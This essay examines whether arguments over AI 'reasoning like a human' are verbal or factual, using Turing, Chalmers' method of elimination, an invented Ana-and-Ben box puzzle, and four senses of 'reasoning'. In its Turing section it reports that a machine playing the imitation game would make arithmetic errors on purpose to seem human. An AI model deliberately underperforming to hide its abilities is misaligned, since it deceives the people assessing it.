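# Whether Disputes about AI Reasoning Like Humans Are Verbal or Substantive

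## What people disagree about when they ask whether AI reasons like a human

Researchers disagree about whether certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems reason like humans, often after seeing the same test results. Most of these systems are language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Part of the disagreement is about how these networks arrive at their answers. Another part may be only about words, because the sentence "This model reasons like a human" leaves open which system it is about, what counts as reasoning, and which people the system is supposed to resemble, and in what respect.

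### Which system, which reasoning, which humans

A language model is a network of simple computing units, joined by adjustable numerical weights, that developers train to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After this training, on up to trillions of words, the network continues text well but follows instructions badly. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies.

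A language model may be able to reason even though it was first trained to predict tokens. Some infer from this training that the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores the model's later training and treats the task that shaped the model as a full description of what the model does.

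Since 2024 developers have also trained models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Millière and Buckner cite results showing that a chain of thought lets a model solve some problems that need many steps in sequence and that the network cannot solve in a single pass from input to output. The chain may not accurately record how the model got its answer. Many products also add a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026) that ChatGPT and its rivals are complex software systems, not just language models. "This model" can therefore mean the bare network, the network with its chain of thought, or the whole system. If one person denies that the bare network does long multiplication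 as a schoolchild does, and another says that the network does so when it writes out each line, they are not contradicting each other.

The verb "reasons" also has no settled meaning. Some philosophers apply it only to someone who takes the premises to justify the conclusion, while others also apply it to sufficiently general processing in animals and machines.

"Like a human" is also ambiguous, because actual people fall short of the ideal reasoner in a logic textbook. A 2023 dispute illustrates the difference. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, on a long series of small invented tasks, each with its own rules, to teach it to infer new rules from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made some of their characteristic errors. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations and could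 not apply a rule to more repetitions than its training had included. Millière and Buckner trace the dispute to two standards of comparison: a perfect rule-following system and the somewhat unsystematic people who take part in experiments. Even someone who compares AI with actual people still has to specify whether the similarity is in the answers, the mistakes, the effort or the steps.

### The suspicion that the question is about words

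Doubts about such questions are older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) took up the question "Can machines think?" He refused to define its terms by common usage because the answer would then come from an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one based on a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

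Turing wrote that he believed the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction combines two different changes, one in how people use the word "think" and one in what they believe about machines.

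Turing knew that the imitation game does not test how a machine produces its answers. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. His reply addresses the worry that the game would unfairly fail a machine that thinks differently, but not the possibility that a machine could pass by means no person uses. His own paper contains an example of the latter. In a specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy did not give it away.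 Such mistakes would look human but have an entirely different cause from a person's mistakes.

Language models now reliably pass short controlled versions of the Turing test, according to Millière and Buckner, who cite experiments from 2025. Ball reports in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?* that nearly all the expert speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper agreed that the test is largely meaningless and always was, because people so readily project minds onto mindless things. Turing's substitute question has therefore been answered, but people who cared about the original question, whether machines can think, have not accepted the substitute.

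The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984), in a conference address titled *The threats to computing science*, called the question whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He gave no argument, and an irrelevant question can still be a factual one, but his comparison suggests that the question is about word use. Anyone can find out how a submarine moves through water. English speakers don't call that swimming, and submarines would be no different if they did.

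A passage that the quotation site Quotewise attributes to the linguist Noam Chomsky, without naming the work, compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese to asking whether robots can murder or aeroplanes can fly. It calls these "questions of decision, not fact", and the decision is whether to stretch a word beyond its ordinary use. Chomsky counts Turing as an ally. In Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*, he complains that work on the Turing test overlooks Turing's own remark that the question of whether machines can think is meaningless. Turing did dismiss that question, but he spent most of the same paper defending a substitute that he thought had a definite answer.

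The comparisons with submarines and aeroplanes are persuasive because engineers already know how both machines move. Researchers have traced the internal workings behind some of language models' narrow abilities, such as making a verb agree with its subject, but they have no such account of how a large model solves a hard problem. The words "like a human" also raise a question that Dijkstra and Chomsky did not discuss. English speakers agreed long ago to say that aeroplanes fly, but whether an aeroplane flies like a bird is a question of aerodynamics. Both get lift from air moving over a wing, but only the bird gets its thrust by flapping. The dispute over "reasons" is therefore more plausibly verbal than the dispute over "like a human", at least once a speaker says which likeness is meant.

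### Present positions

Mitchell is willing to say that AI systems reason, but she denies that they reason like humans. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that the way these systems learn and reason is "just really different from the way humans do it". When Strogatz asked what would count as evidence that a system understands, she answered that the word has many meanings and recalled a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types of understanding.

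She gives two kinds of evidence for the difference. First, chatbots fail in ways that people do not. A chatbot will write a coherent short story and then often give odd wrong answers to questions about it. Second, chatbots develop differently. In The Yale Review she contrasts people, who have bodies and motives and explore the world, with networks that passively predict text. But she also told Strogatz that researchers cannot look inside these models well enough to say how one solved a difficult problem, so her case that the models use a different method includes little direct observation of that method.

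Millière and Buckner say that possible verbal disputes over the definition of reasoning muddle the debate, and their own answer depends on the definition. If reasoning requires beliefs and a thinker who endorses the premises, they find the case for it in language models tenuous. If it requires only general processing that is sensitive to structure, they see growing evidence that these networks can do it "in principle, if not in practice". That qualification matters because some of the clearest evidence comes from networks trained on formal tasks, and they warn that extending it to models trained on ordinary text is complicated.

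Researchers who think AI uses a human-like process tend to speak of meaning or understanding more than reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. On one theory of human cognition, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and they argued that the models work in a way that approximates this. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, quote them as an example of the view that these models understand. Such roles consist largely of inferences, so the claim also applies to reasoning, though it predates reasoning models. Millière and Buckner doubt that statistical correlations in text amount to inferential roles; the models may only simulate them.

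A person can think that AI resembles humans in one respect but not in another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a model of the world and of people's hopes and motives. In 2025, according to The Yale Review, he said that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". The two statements are compatible, because a system can learn a good deal about the world and still apply what it has learned to new cases less well than a person would. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a stronger claim in 2022, writing that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Other scholars reject the comparison with an individual mind. They class language models with libraries and the printing press, as technologies that give people access to what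 other people know.

In 2022, pollsters asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The split may partly reflect different uses of words rather than different views of what machines can do, because the survey did not define "understand". Two respondents with identical expectations of future models could have answered differently because one set a higher bar for "nontrivial".

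### What a high score leaves open

When that survey went out, a sceptic could still point to a long list of intellectual tasks that language models performed badly. By the middle of 2026 that argument was much weaker in mathematics and programming. Millière and Buckner note that leading models had matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. AI systems had also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Strogatz brought up an AI model's recent solution to the unit distance problem, the mathematician Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model had combined two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell agreed that such a step is creative, but she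 did not withdraw her view that these systems work differently from people.

A score counts correct answers, so any two procedures that give the same answers on a test earn the same score, however differently they work. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that converses perfectly by looking up each reply in a table of all possible conversations. Language models don't work this way, because they produce text that their training data did not contain and can memorise only a limited amount. But milder versions of the problem do occur.

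Mitchell's favourite example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Many scientists believed he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then arranged trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, and others in which the questioner did not know the answer. Hans failed in both. He had been reading small, unconscious signals that appeared in the questioner's face when his taps reached the right number.

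There are similar examples among language models. BERT came close to human performance on a test of choosing which of two statements fits a given argument. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the correct choice, and when they altered the items to remove this pattern, BERT did no better than guessing. BERT is old by the standards of 2026, but Mitchell described a similar case in her interview. An AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and it could still answer them when the experimenters withheld the diagrams.

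In each of these experiments, the experimenter thinks of a rival procedure that would also give the right answers, then finds conditions under which the two procedures would give different ones. Researchers at Apple did this with school arithmetic by adding irrelevant details to word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. In 2025 the researchers reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations. Developers have since replaced those models, so the finding is weak evidence about the newest ones. A failure also doesn't prove that an ability is absent, because incidental obstacles can keep a competent system from showing what it can do, just as nerves can make a capable student do badly in an exam.

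The model cannot have recalled a published solution to the unit distance problem, because there was none. That rules out one rival explanation, but several others remain. To choose among them, Mitchell said she would need to know how much intermediate text the model wrote, how many wrong paths it followed, and how it identified the right one. She compared it with a 1970s program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the few interesting ones. A current model evidently does better. But it might do so by trying and checking combinations on a scale that no mathematician could manage, or by identifying early which combination was promising, and the finished proof could be the same in both cases.

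## How to tell a verbal dispute from a substantive one

Two people could agree on every detail of how a model found a proof and still disagree about whether it reasoned like a mathematician. William James gave a standard example of this kind of disagreement in *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree. The squirrel moves round the trunk as he walks, so the trunk is always between them. A group of people argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel, and James told them that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean that the man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does go round it. If they mean that he is in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel's front always faces him. James wrote that once this distinction is made, "there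 is no occasion for any farther dispute."

### What makes a dispute verbal

David Chalmers turned James's diagnosis into a definition in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. The people under the tree agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, but some say the man went round the squirrel and others deny it, because they disagree about what "go round" means.

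A dispute is verbal only if a disagreement about a word explains it. Chalmers rules out roundabout explanations, such as a quarrel over a word that makes two people enemies who then contradict each other about everything. A rough check is whether the parties would agree on the disputed sentence if they agreed on what the word means. In his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers contrasts the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, which ends once people agree on what "planet" means, with the dispute over whether Oswald killed Kennedy, which can continue even when people agree on what "killed" means.

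A dispute can be verbal even if neither party can define the word at issue. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, but also lists the lungs and warm blood that distinguish it from other fish. He and the biologist Linnaeus could agree about every feature of the animal and still disagree about whether being a "fish" depends on outward resemblance or on biology. Neither needs to have a definition in mind. Many people confidently use the word "reason" without having one.

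On a stricter account, a dispute is verbal only if the two parties use the same words to make different claims, so that both can be right. Chalmers calls these disputes narrowly verbal and thinks the account leaves out too much. People often mean by a word whatever their community means by it, even when they are mistaken about what that is. In an example from Chalmers's slides, one speaker says "I am flying", another objects that he is not propelling himself about in the air, and he replies that flying does not require it. If English usage favours the objector, then both speakers are using "fly" in its English sense, they contradict each other, and the first speaker is wrong. But his mistake is about the word, since both know what is happening in the air. Chalmers calls such disputes broadly verbal, and his definition covers them. By the same standard, a dispute over whether "reason" applies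 to machines is still verbal if a sceptic can win it by proving from a dictionary that the word does not apply.

Someone could object that the flying dispute is about what flying is, and so is not verbal. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers offers to call such disputes "schmerbal" instead. He says the label doesn't matter, because the dispute is just as pointless under either name.

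Many disputes are partly verbal, because the parties disagree about both a word and the facts. Chalmers thinks that verbal disputes run through nearly all the philosophical literature on questions such as "What is knowledge?" and "What is free will?", alongside substantive ones. Agreement can be verbal too. Two people may both say that a model reasons, one meaning that its written steps follow from one another and the other meaning that it is aware of what it is doing. They will disagree when someone asks whether the model has experiences.

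By this definition, whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the parties believe, so people can have either kind of dispute over the same sentence. A dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel" may be verbal if everyone agrees about how the squirrel moved, but it is factual if everyone agrees that the man went round some animal and some think it was a mouse. The same applies to "This model reasons like a human." Two engineers who have studied a model together may be arguing about a word, but if one of them argues with a journalist who believes that the model looks up its answers in a database, they are arguing about how it works. Dijkstra's comparison with submarines therefore cannot show that the question of whether machines think is verbal for everybody.

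### Hirsch's criterion

The philosopher Eli Hirsch proposed a test based on translation. In Chalmers's paraphrase, we imagine two communities, one where everyone talks as the first party to the dispute does and another where everyone talks as the second does. The dispute is verbal if the parties, interpreting both ways of talking correctly, would agree that each of them speaks the truth in their own language. The squirrel dispute counts as verbal by this test. If everyone in one community said that the man goes round the squirrel and everyone in the other denied it, a competent translator would report that both are right. The test also works for people who defer to their community's usage, because it gives each of them a community that talks as they do.

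Chalmers finds Hirsch's test useful but too narrow. Suppose Sue said something false that she did not believe to be false. One person says, "Sue did not lie." Another says, "Sue lied," because he assumes that any false statement is a lie, though he would take this back if he reflected on what lying is. Chalmers supposes that both people have the same concept of lying and that the second has applied it carelessly. A community that talked like him could have that concept too, and "Sue lied" would then be false in their language as well as in ours. By Hirsch's test, the dispute is not verbal. Yet the two people agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how badly she behaved, and they disagree only about whether to call it lying.

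The same can happen in arguments about AI. Someone who says that a chatbot cannot be reasoning because it makes mistakes may withdraw the claim after remembering that people often reason badly, without having learned anything new about the chatbot.

### The method of elimination

Chalmers's own procedure does not require the parties to work out what the contested word means. They give it up and see whether they still have something to disagree about. The method of elimination has three steps:

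1. Bar the contested word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree. This disagreement must be part of the original dispute, and it must not be verbal itself.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by, and the parties can argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, with an exception for certain very basic concepts.

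Roughly, a disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original sentence. Chalmers adds that this agreement must not come merely from settling what the disputed word means. Suppose two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet both defer to the president of an astronomical society on what "planet" means, but disagree about who the president is. That is a factual question, and answering it would settle their argument, but only because they would then know whose usage to follow. When the parties cannot tell whether a new disagreement is verbal, they bar another word and repeat the procedure.

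Chalmers applies the method to free will. One person says that free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and another denies it. They then try to state their disagreement without using the term "free will". They may find that they disagree about whether people would be morally responsible for their actions if determinism were true, which looks like a substantive dispute. Another pair may find they agree that determinism allows some moral responsibility, but not enough to justify punishing people because they deserve to suffer. This second pair disagreed only about how much responsibility the phrase "free will" implies.

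When each side can define the disputed term, it is quicker to give each definition its own subscript. Suppose one person defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. Then they look for disagreements about either, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. Some people will object that the two still disagree about which ability is really freedom. Chalmers replies that they may disagree about which one fits ordinary usage, which linguists and psychologists can investigate. But once they agree about everything else, including how valuable each ability is, he cannot see what is left to argue about.

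The method fails when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "tall" were the only descriptive word in a language, people who gave it up could no longer state a disagreement about someone's height, although the disagreement would be factual. Chalmers believes that English has this problem with a few concepts, which he calls bedrock. For example, two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If they stop using "conscious", they will argue about whether the mouse has experiences, which is the same question. If they also give up all related words, they can no longer state their disagreement, but Chalmers does not conclude that it was verbal. His candidates for bedrock concepts include consciousness, some uses of "ought" in morality and in judging beliefs, and possibly existence and explanation.

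Chalmers's choice of consciousness as a bedrock concept is controversial. Daniel Dennett argued that once people know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, no real question about its consciousness remains. Hirsch's approach favours interpretations on which speakers make few errors. If one community says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are, a charitable interpreter will conclude that they mean different things. If consciousness is bedrock, however, they may mean the same thing, in which case one community is badly wrong. But Chalmers does not want people to claim that a concept is bedrock whenever they run short of arguments. For example, if two people agreed on every fact about a vehicle that they could state without "car" or its synonyms, and still disagreed about whether it was a car, they would be arguing about a word.

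Reasoning is not among his candidates, and it resembles free will more than consciousness, since people who argue about it can usually say what they disagree about in other terms. However, some of those terms may be bedrock. A person who thinks that reasoning requires awareness, or requires regarding premises as justifying a conclusion, will still need the notion of consciousness or of justification after giving up the word "reason". Elimination would then turn the dispute about AI reasoning into an older and harder one about consciousness or justification, and could go no further.

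### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben give a language model a logic puzzle. A coin is in one of three boxes, and exactly one of the labels on the boxes is true. The red box is labeled "The coin is in this box", the blue box is labeled "The coin is not in this box", and the green box is labeled "The coin is not in the red box". The model writes a few lines about each possibility. If the coin were in the red box, the red and blue labels would both be true. If it were in the green box, the blue and green labels would both be true. If it is in the blue box, only the green label is true. The model correctly concludes that the coin is in the blue box. Ana says that the model reasons like a person, and Ben says that it does not.

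A friend tells them to stop using "reason" and "think". She also bars "infer", "deduce" and "work out", because using them would restart the same argument.

In one version of the story, Ana and Ben compare everything they believe about the model. They agree that its answer depended on the content of the three labels, and that it got from the labels to the answer by checking one box after another. They expect it to do as well on a hundred reworded puzzles as on this one. They also agree that it has no commitment to its conclusion of the kind a person would have, and no stake in being right. When the friend asks what else they disagree about, neither can name anything. Ana calls any such process of getting from the labels to the answer "reasoning like a person", while Ben uses the phrase only for someone who is also committed to the conclusion. If they call these two senses reasoning₁ and reasoning₂,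 Ben accepts that the model reasons₁ like a person, and Ana accepts that it does not reason₂ like one. They then have nothing left to dispute, so their disagreement was wholly verbal.

In another version, Ana and Ben still disagree after giving up the words. Ben believes that puzzles about labelled boxes are common in the model's training text and that the model adapted a familiar solution, including its lines of explanation. Ana believes the model arrived at the answer from these three labels, without needing a familiar solution to adapt. They therefore predict different results on reworded puzzles. Suppose they change only the green label, removing "not" so that it reads "The coin is in the red box". The coin must now be in the green box, because that is the only location that makes exactly one label true. Ben predicts that the model will still answer "blue", and Ana predicts that it will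 answer "green". They could also replace the boxes with three suspects, only one of whom is telling the truth, and write a hundred variations. Ben expects the model to get many more of these wrong than it does with the familiar puzzles, while Ana expects hardly any difference.

Ana and Ben can state all of this without using a barred word. It is also part of their original dispute if Ana would withdraw her claim on learning that the model had adapted an old solution, and Ben would withdraw his denial on learning that it had not. In that case, their dispute was at least partly about the facts, and they now have an experiment to run, much like the one in which researchers added remarks about undersized kiwis to arithmetic problems.

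Even if Ana and Ben had predicted the same results, their dispute could still have been substantive, because different procedures can produce the same score. In the version where no disagreement remained, they agreed about both how the model got its answer and how often it would be right.

Suppose the model answers "green" and does well on all the variations. Ben gives up his theory about familiar solutions but still denies that the model reasons like a person. He may have another factual claim, for example that a person would notice at once that the altered green label and the red label say the same thing, so that neither can be the only true one, whereas the model checked every box. The friend can then repeat the procedure with this claim. If Ben has no other factual claim, the rest of the dispute is verbal, and the original dispute was partly verbal. An onlooker cannot tell which is the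 case from Ben's refusal to concede alone, so somebody has to ask him what he means.

### Talking about different things

Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, defines a dispute as merely verbal when the parties are sincere and do not disagree over its subject matter, and only appear to disagree because they use some piece of language differently. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, builds on this definition but objects that Jenkins gives no way to identify a dispute's subject matter. Miller similarly objects that Chalmers holds that disputants must share a context but does not explain how to find out which context is the right one.

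Miller's example is a conversation in a Dublin pub in 2016. People at a long table are discussing American election results, and the talk splits into two groups. During a lull, Evan hears Aidan say at the far end that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and calls back that the figure was 69.8%. They argue, but Aidan means the primary in Alaska and Evan means the one in Hawaii. Each has the right figure, and neither has misunderstood what any English word means.

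To explain such cases, Miller borrows the idea of common ground from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A claim is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. According to Miller, each party in a merely verbal dispute asserts something that is already common ground, but the other fails to recognise this because the two use language differently. The parties must also not intend to argue about language itself.

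The ambiguity of "this model" can cause the same confusion. Suppose that Ana means the network with its chain of thought and Ben means the bare network. They could agree about what "reason" means and about what each system does, and still argue over "This model reasons like a person". If they barred only "reason", they would still disagree about whether "this model" checks the boxes one after another, and might wrongly conclude that their dispute was factual. They need to bar "this model" as well. Chalmers advises people to keep barring words until the remaining dispute is clear, but he has no rule for choosing the next word. Miller's approach can help at that point by prompting them to ask what each speaker takes the other to be talking about.

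Miller's account also has difficulty with the version of Ana and Ben's dispute in which nothing remained to disagree about. They at first thought they disagreed about the model. Each accepted the relevant facts, but neither believed that the other did, so those facts were not common ground in Stalnaker's sense. Read strictly, the account would not classify their dispute as merely verbal until they had compared their views, even though it had been verbal from the start.

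Miller's account handles people who defend positions they do not hold better than Jenkins's does. Jenkins treats sincerity as believing what one says, so a teacher who argues against a student for practice cannot be having a merely verbal dispute. Jenkins has to say instead that the dispute would have been merely verbal if the teacher had been sincere. Miller requires only that the teacher accept the claim during the conversation. Elimination applies to these cases too, because someone in a staged debate about AI can restate an assigned position without the barred word as easily as a believer can.

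In *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, Jackson (2014) classifies a dispute's being merely verbal as a defect in the conversation. The defect, Miller reports, is that there is no agreed question that both parties are trying to answer. If Jackson is right, finding that Ana and Ben talked past each other does not show that either of them had an empty question in mind.

Theodore Sider poses a more radical challenge. He thinks that the world can help to fix what people's words refer to. Vermeulen's 2013 doctoral thesis explains this view with the case of whales. In the early nineteenth century, many people still called whales fish, while others had begun to follow the new scientific classification. On Sider's view, if the scientific class marks a real division in nature better than any other candidate, both groups were referring to that class, and those who included whales in it were wrong.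 Similarly, if one natural kind of process is close to what everyone uses "reasoning" for, Ana and Ben are both referring to it, and one of them is wrong even in the version where no disagreement remained. Chalmers could reply that Ana and Ben already agree about what the model does and lacks, so whoever is wrong is missing only a fact about which process "reasoning" refers to. That reply is convincing if they know all the relevant facts about the process. If they don't, research into what human reasoning is could give them something new to disagree about.

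### When the choice of word matters

Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. A court may have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and the answer affects people's lives. Parties to a contract may need to know what one of its terms covers. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" express condemnation, so applying one of them to an act changes a community's attitude towards it. Chalmers reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing important depends on the word.

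In 1818, a Manhattan jury had to answer a verbal question, whether a whale was a fish, to determine whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil. Vermeulen takes the example from the historian D. Graham Burnett. Facts about lungs and warm blood could not settle the matter, because someone still had to decide whether the distinctions that matter to biologists should also matter to the tax collector. Vermeulen calls such disputes vital and argues that elimination is a poor way to resolve them, because it sets aside the word whose use people need to decide. It is better to revise the word with its purpose in mind. For instance, lawmakers could distinguish "biological fish" from "legal fish", or describe the taxable category as "fish plus whales".

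The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have argued that people often press for a particular use of a word while appearing to describe the world, a practice known as metalinguistic negotiation. For example, a person may say "Waterboarding is torture" while knowing that some legal definition excludes it, in order to promote a definition that includes it. Pointing out that the two sides use "torture" differently will not end the argument, because they disagree about how people ought to use the word. Miller also distinguishes disputes about how to use a word, such as whether "literally" may mean "figuratively", from merely verbal ones.

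The theory awkwardly implies that many people in such arguments are mistaken about their own dispute, since they will insist that they are talking about torture, or about reasoning, and not about a word. When two people who seem to agree on the facts go on arguing about whether AI reasons, they may be negotiating over the word, or they may have a factual disagreement that they have not yet been able to state. It makes sense to try elimination first, since people can choose a word more sensibly once they know what they agree about. Chalmers does not object to negotiating over the word afterwards. He regards questions about what a word ought to mean as substantive, and he thinks the argument over Pluto is best understood as a dispute about such a question.

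Calling a model a reasoner could affect how far people trust it. Someone who hears that a model reasons may rely on it to handle unfamiliar problems, as people who reason well usually can. Developers already sell "reasoning models", and a customer can easily take the name as a promise of this ability. A customer deciding when to rely on the model would learn more from the results of Ana and Ben's hundred reworded puzzles than from any decision about whether to call it a reasoner.

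Responsibility is closer to the case of the whale. If a law entitled rejected loan applicants to a "reasoned decision", and a bank left these decisions to a language model, a court might have to rule on whether the model reasons. The judges could know exactly how the software works and still have to decide what the law should require of the bank. Outside court, people who say the model reasoned its way to a refusal may start to blame it and forget the managers who chose to use it. But whether those managers should answer for the refusal is a moral question that can be stated without the word "reason".

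The bedrock problem arises again with moral standing, the status of a being whose interests count for their own sake. If moral standing depends on consciousness, Ana and Ben could settle everything about the boxes and their labels without learning whether the model has moral standing. Anyone who holds instead that reasoning is enough would have to say whether reasoning₁ suffices or only reasoning₂ does. Ana and Ben could disagree sharply about that even though they agree about how the model solves puzzles.

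## What "reasoning" means to each side

Ana and Ben needed only two meanings of "reasoning" to sort out their argument about the boxes, but philosophers and AI researchers use the word in at least four ways. The list below therefore uses new numbering.

### Four senses

1. A system reasons₁ if it reaches correct conclusions on problems that take several steps to solve.
2. A system reasons₂ if it moves from one state to another in a way that reliably follows valid or probable inference. An inference is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and probable if the premises make the conclusion likely. A state can be a belief, a written sentence or a pattern of activity in a network.
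3. A system reasons₃ if its moves from premises to conclusions follow rules that apply whatever the premises are about.
4. Someone reasons₄ if they take the premises to support a conclusion and draw it because of that.

Engineers often use "reasoning" in a sense close to reasoning₁. The blog post *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless* (2025) defines reasoning in language models as producing more intermediate tokens and performing better. Its author thinks the name "reasoning model" implies nothing more.

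Reasoning₂ concerns the steps as well as the answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) attributes part of the uncertainty about language models to researchers measuring accuracy without investigating how the models reasoned. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) came closer to testing for reasoning₂ by checking whether 25 models could tell logically correct inferences from fallacious ones, using sentences such as "If Ann has a queen, then Bob has a jack". Developers have since replaced those models, but the test design still works.

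The standard example of a rule for reasoning₃ is modus ponens, which lets one conclude "q" from "if p, then q" and "p", whatever the subject. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, contrast it with a system built to go from "it is raining" straight to "the streets are wet". That system also follows a rule, but the rule applies only to rain and streets.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian calls the requirement in reasoning₄ the taking condition. As Smithies quotes it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, nobody infers anything without "taking his premises to support his conclusion" and reaching the conclusion for that reason. An example from Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, shows what the condition adds. Whenever a depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The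 content of the first thought causes the second, but he does not regard his fun as evidence of suffering, so he has not inferred anything.

Boghossian uses this example against the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who counts any transition between representations as reasoning if it depends on their content. Kornblith's own example is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. The plover stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned from experience that the animal is harmless. Kornblith calls that reasoning and Boghossian does not, although they agree about what the bird does.

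### Four test cases

A pocket calculator, a person who guesses well, a person misled by content and a reasoning model get different verdicts under the four definitions.

| | Reasons₁ (correct answers) | Reasons₂ (reliable steps) | Reasons₃ (general rules) | Reasons₄ (taking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, in arithmetic | Yes, in arithmetic | Only for numbers | No |
| Person who guesses well | Yes, while the guesses are right | No | No | No |
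| Person misled by content | Not on this problem | Not on this problem | Possibly | Yes |
| Reasoning model | Yes, on many problems | Often | Open | Disputed |

A calculator goes through several steps to multiply 34 by 27 and gets 918. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a calculator reasons can make the standard for reasoning₁ stricter by requiring correct answers across many subjects. Rothschild (2024) uses a standard like this in *Language and Thought*. He is impressed that language models draw sensible conclusions about physical objects, people's aims, numbers and much else, sometimes within a single inference. In his example, a model worked out what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. A calculator and a program that only plays chess both fail this broader test.

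The good guesser reads detective novels and names the murderer by picking the character she likes least. As long as her guesses happen to be right, she reasons₁, which suggests that the definition of reasoning₁ misses something. If she were right twenty times in a row, her friends would suspect that she was picking up clues without noticing, and if she were, she would reason₂ too. Boghossian gives a mathematical version of the problem. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody could properly infer it from them in one step, because nobody can see in one step that it follows.

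A person can reason₄ badly, for example by accepting this argument: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, as replacing "roses" with "cats" shows. The person is misled by already knowing that roses are flowers, but still takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason, which is reasoning₄. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, explicitly includes unjustified inferences in his subject. Mistakes count against reasoning₁ and reasoning₂, because these are achievements. But a list of a model's mistakes is no evidence that it fails to reason₄, since people who reason₄ often make mistakes.

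The same man may also reason₃, because a mind can contain a rule and often fail to apply it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum compare such lapses to those of a person with aphasia who knows English but cannot produce a sentence because of brain damage.

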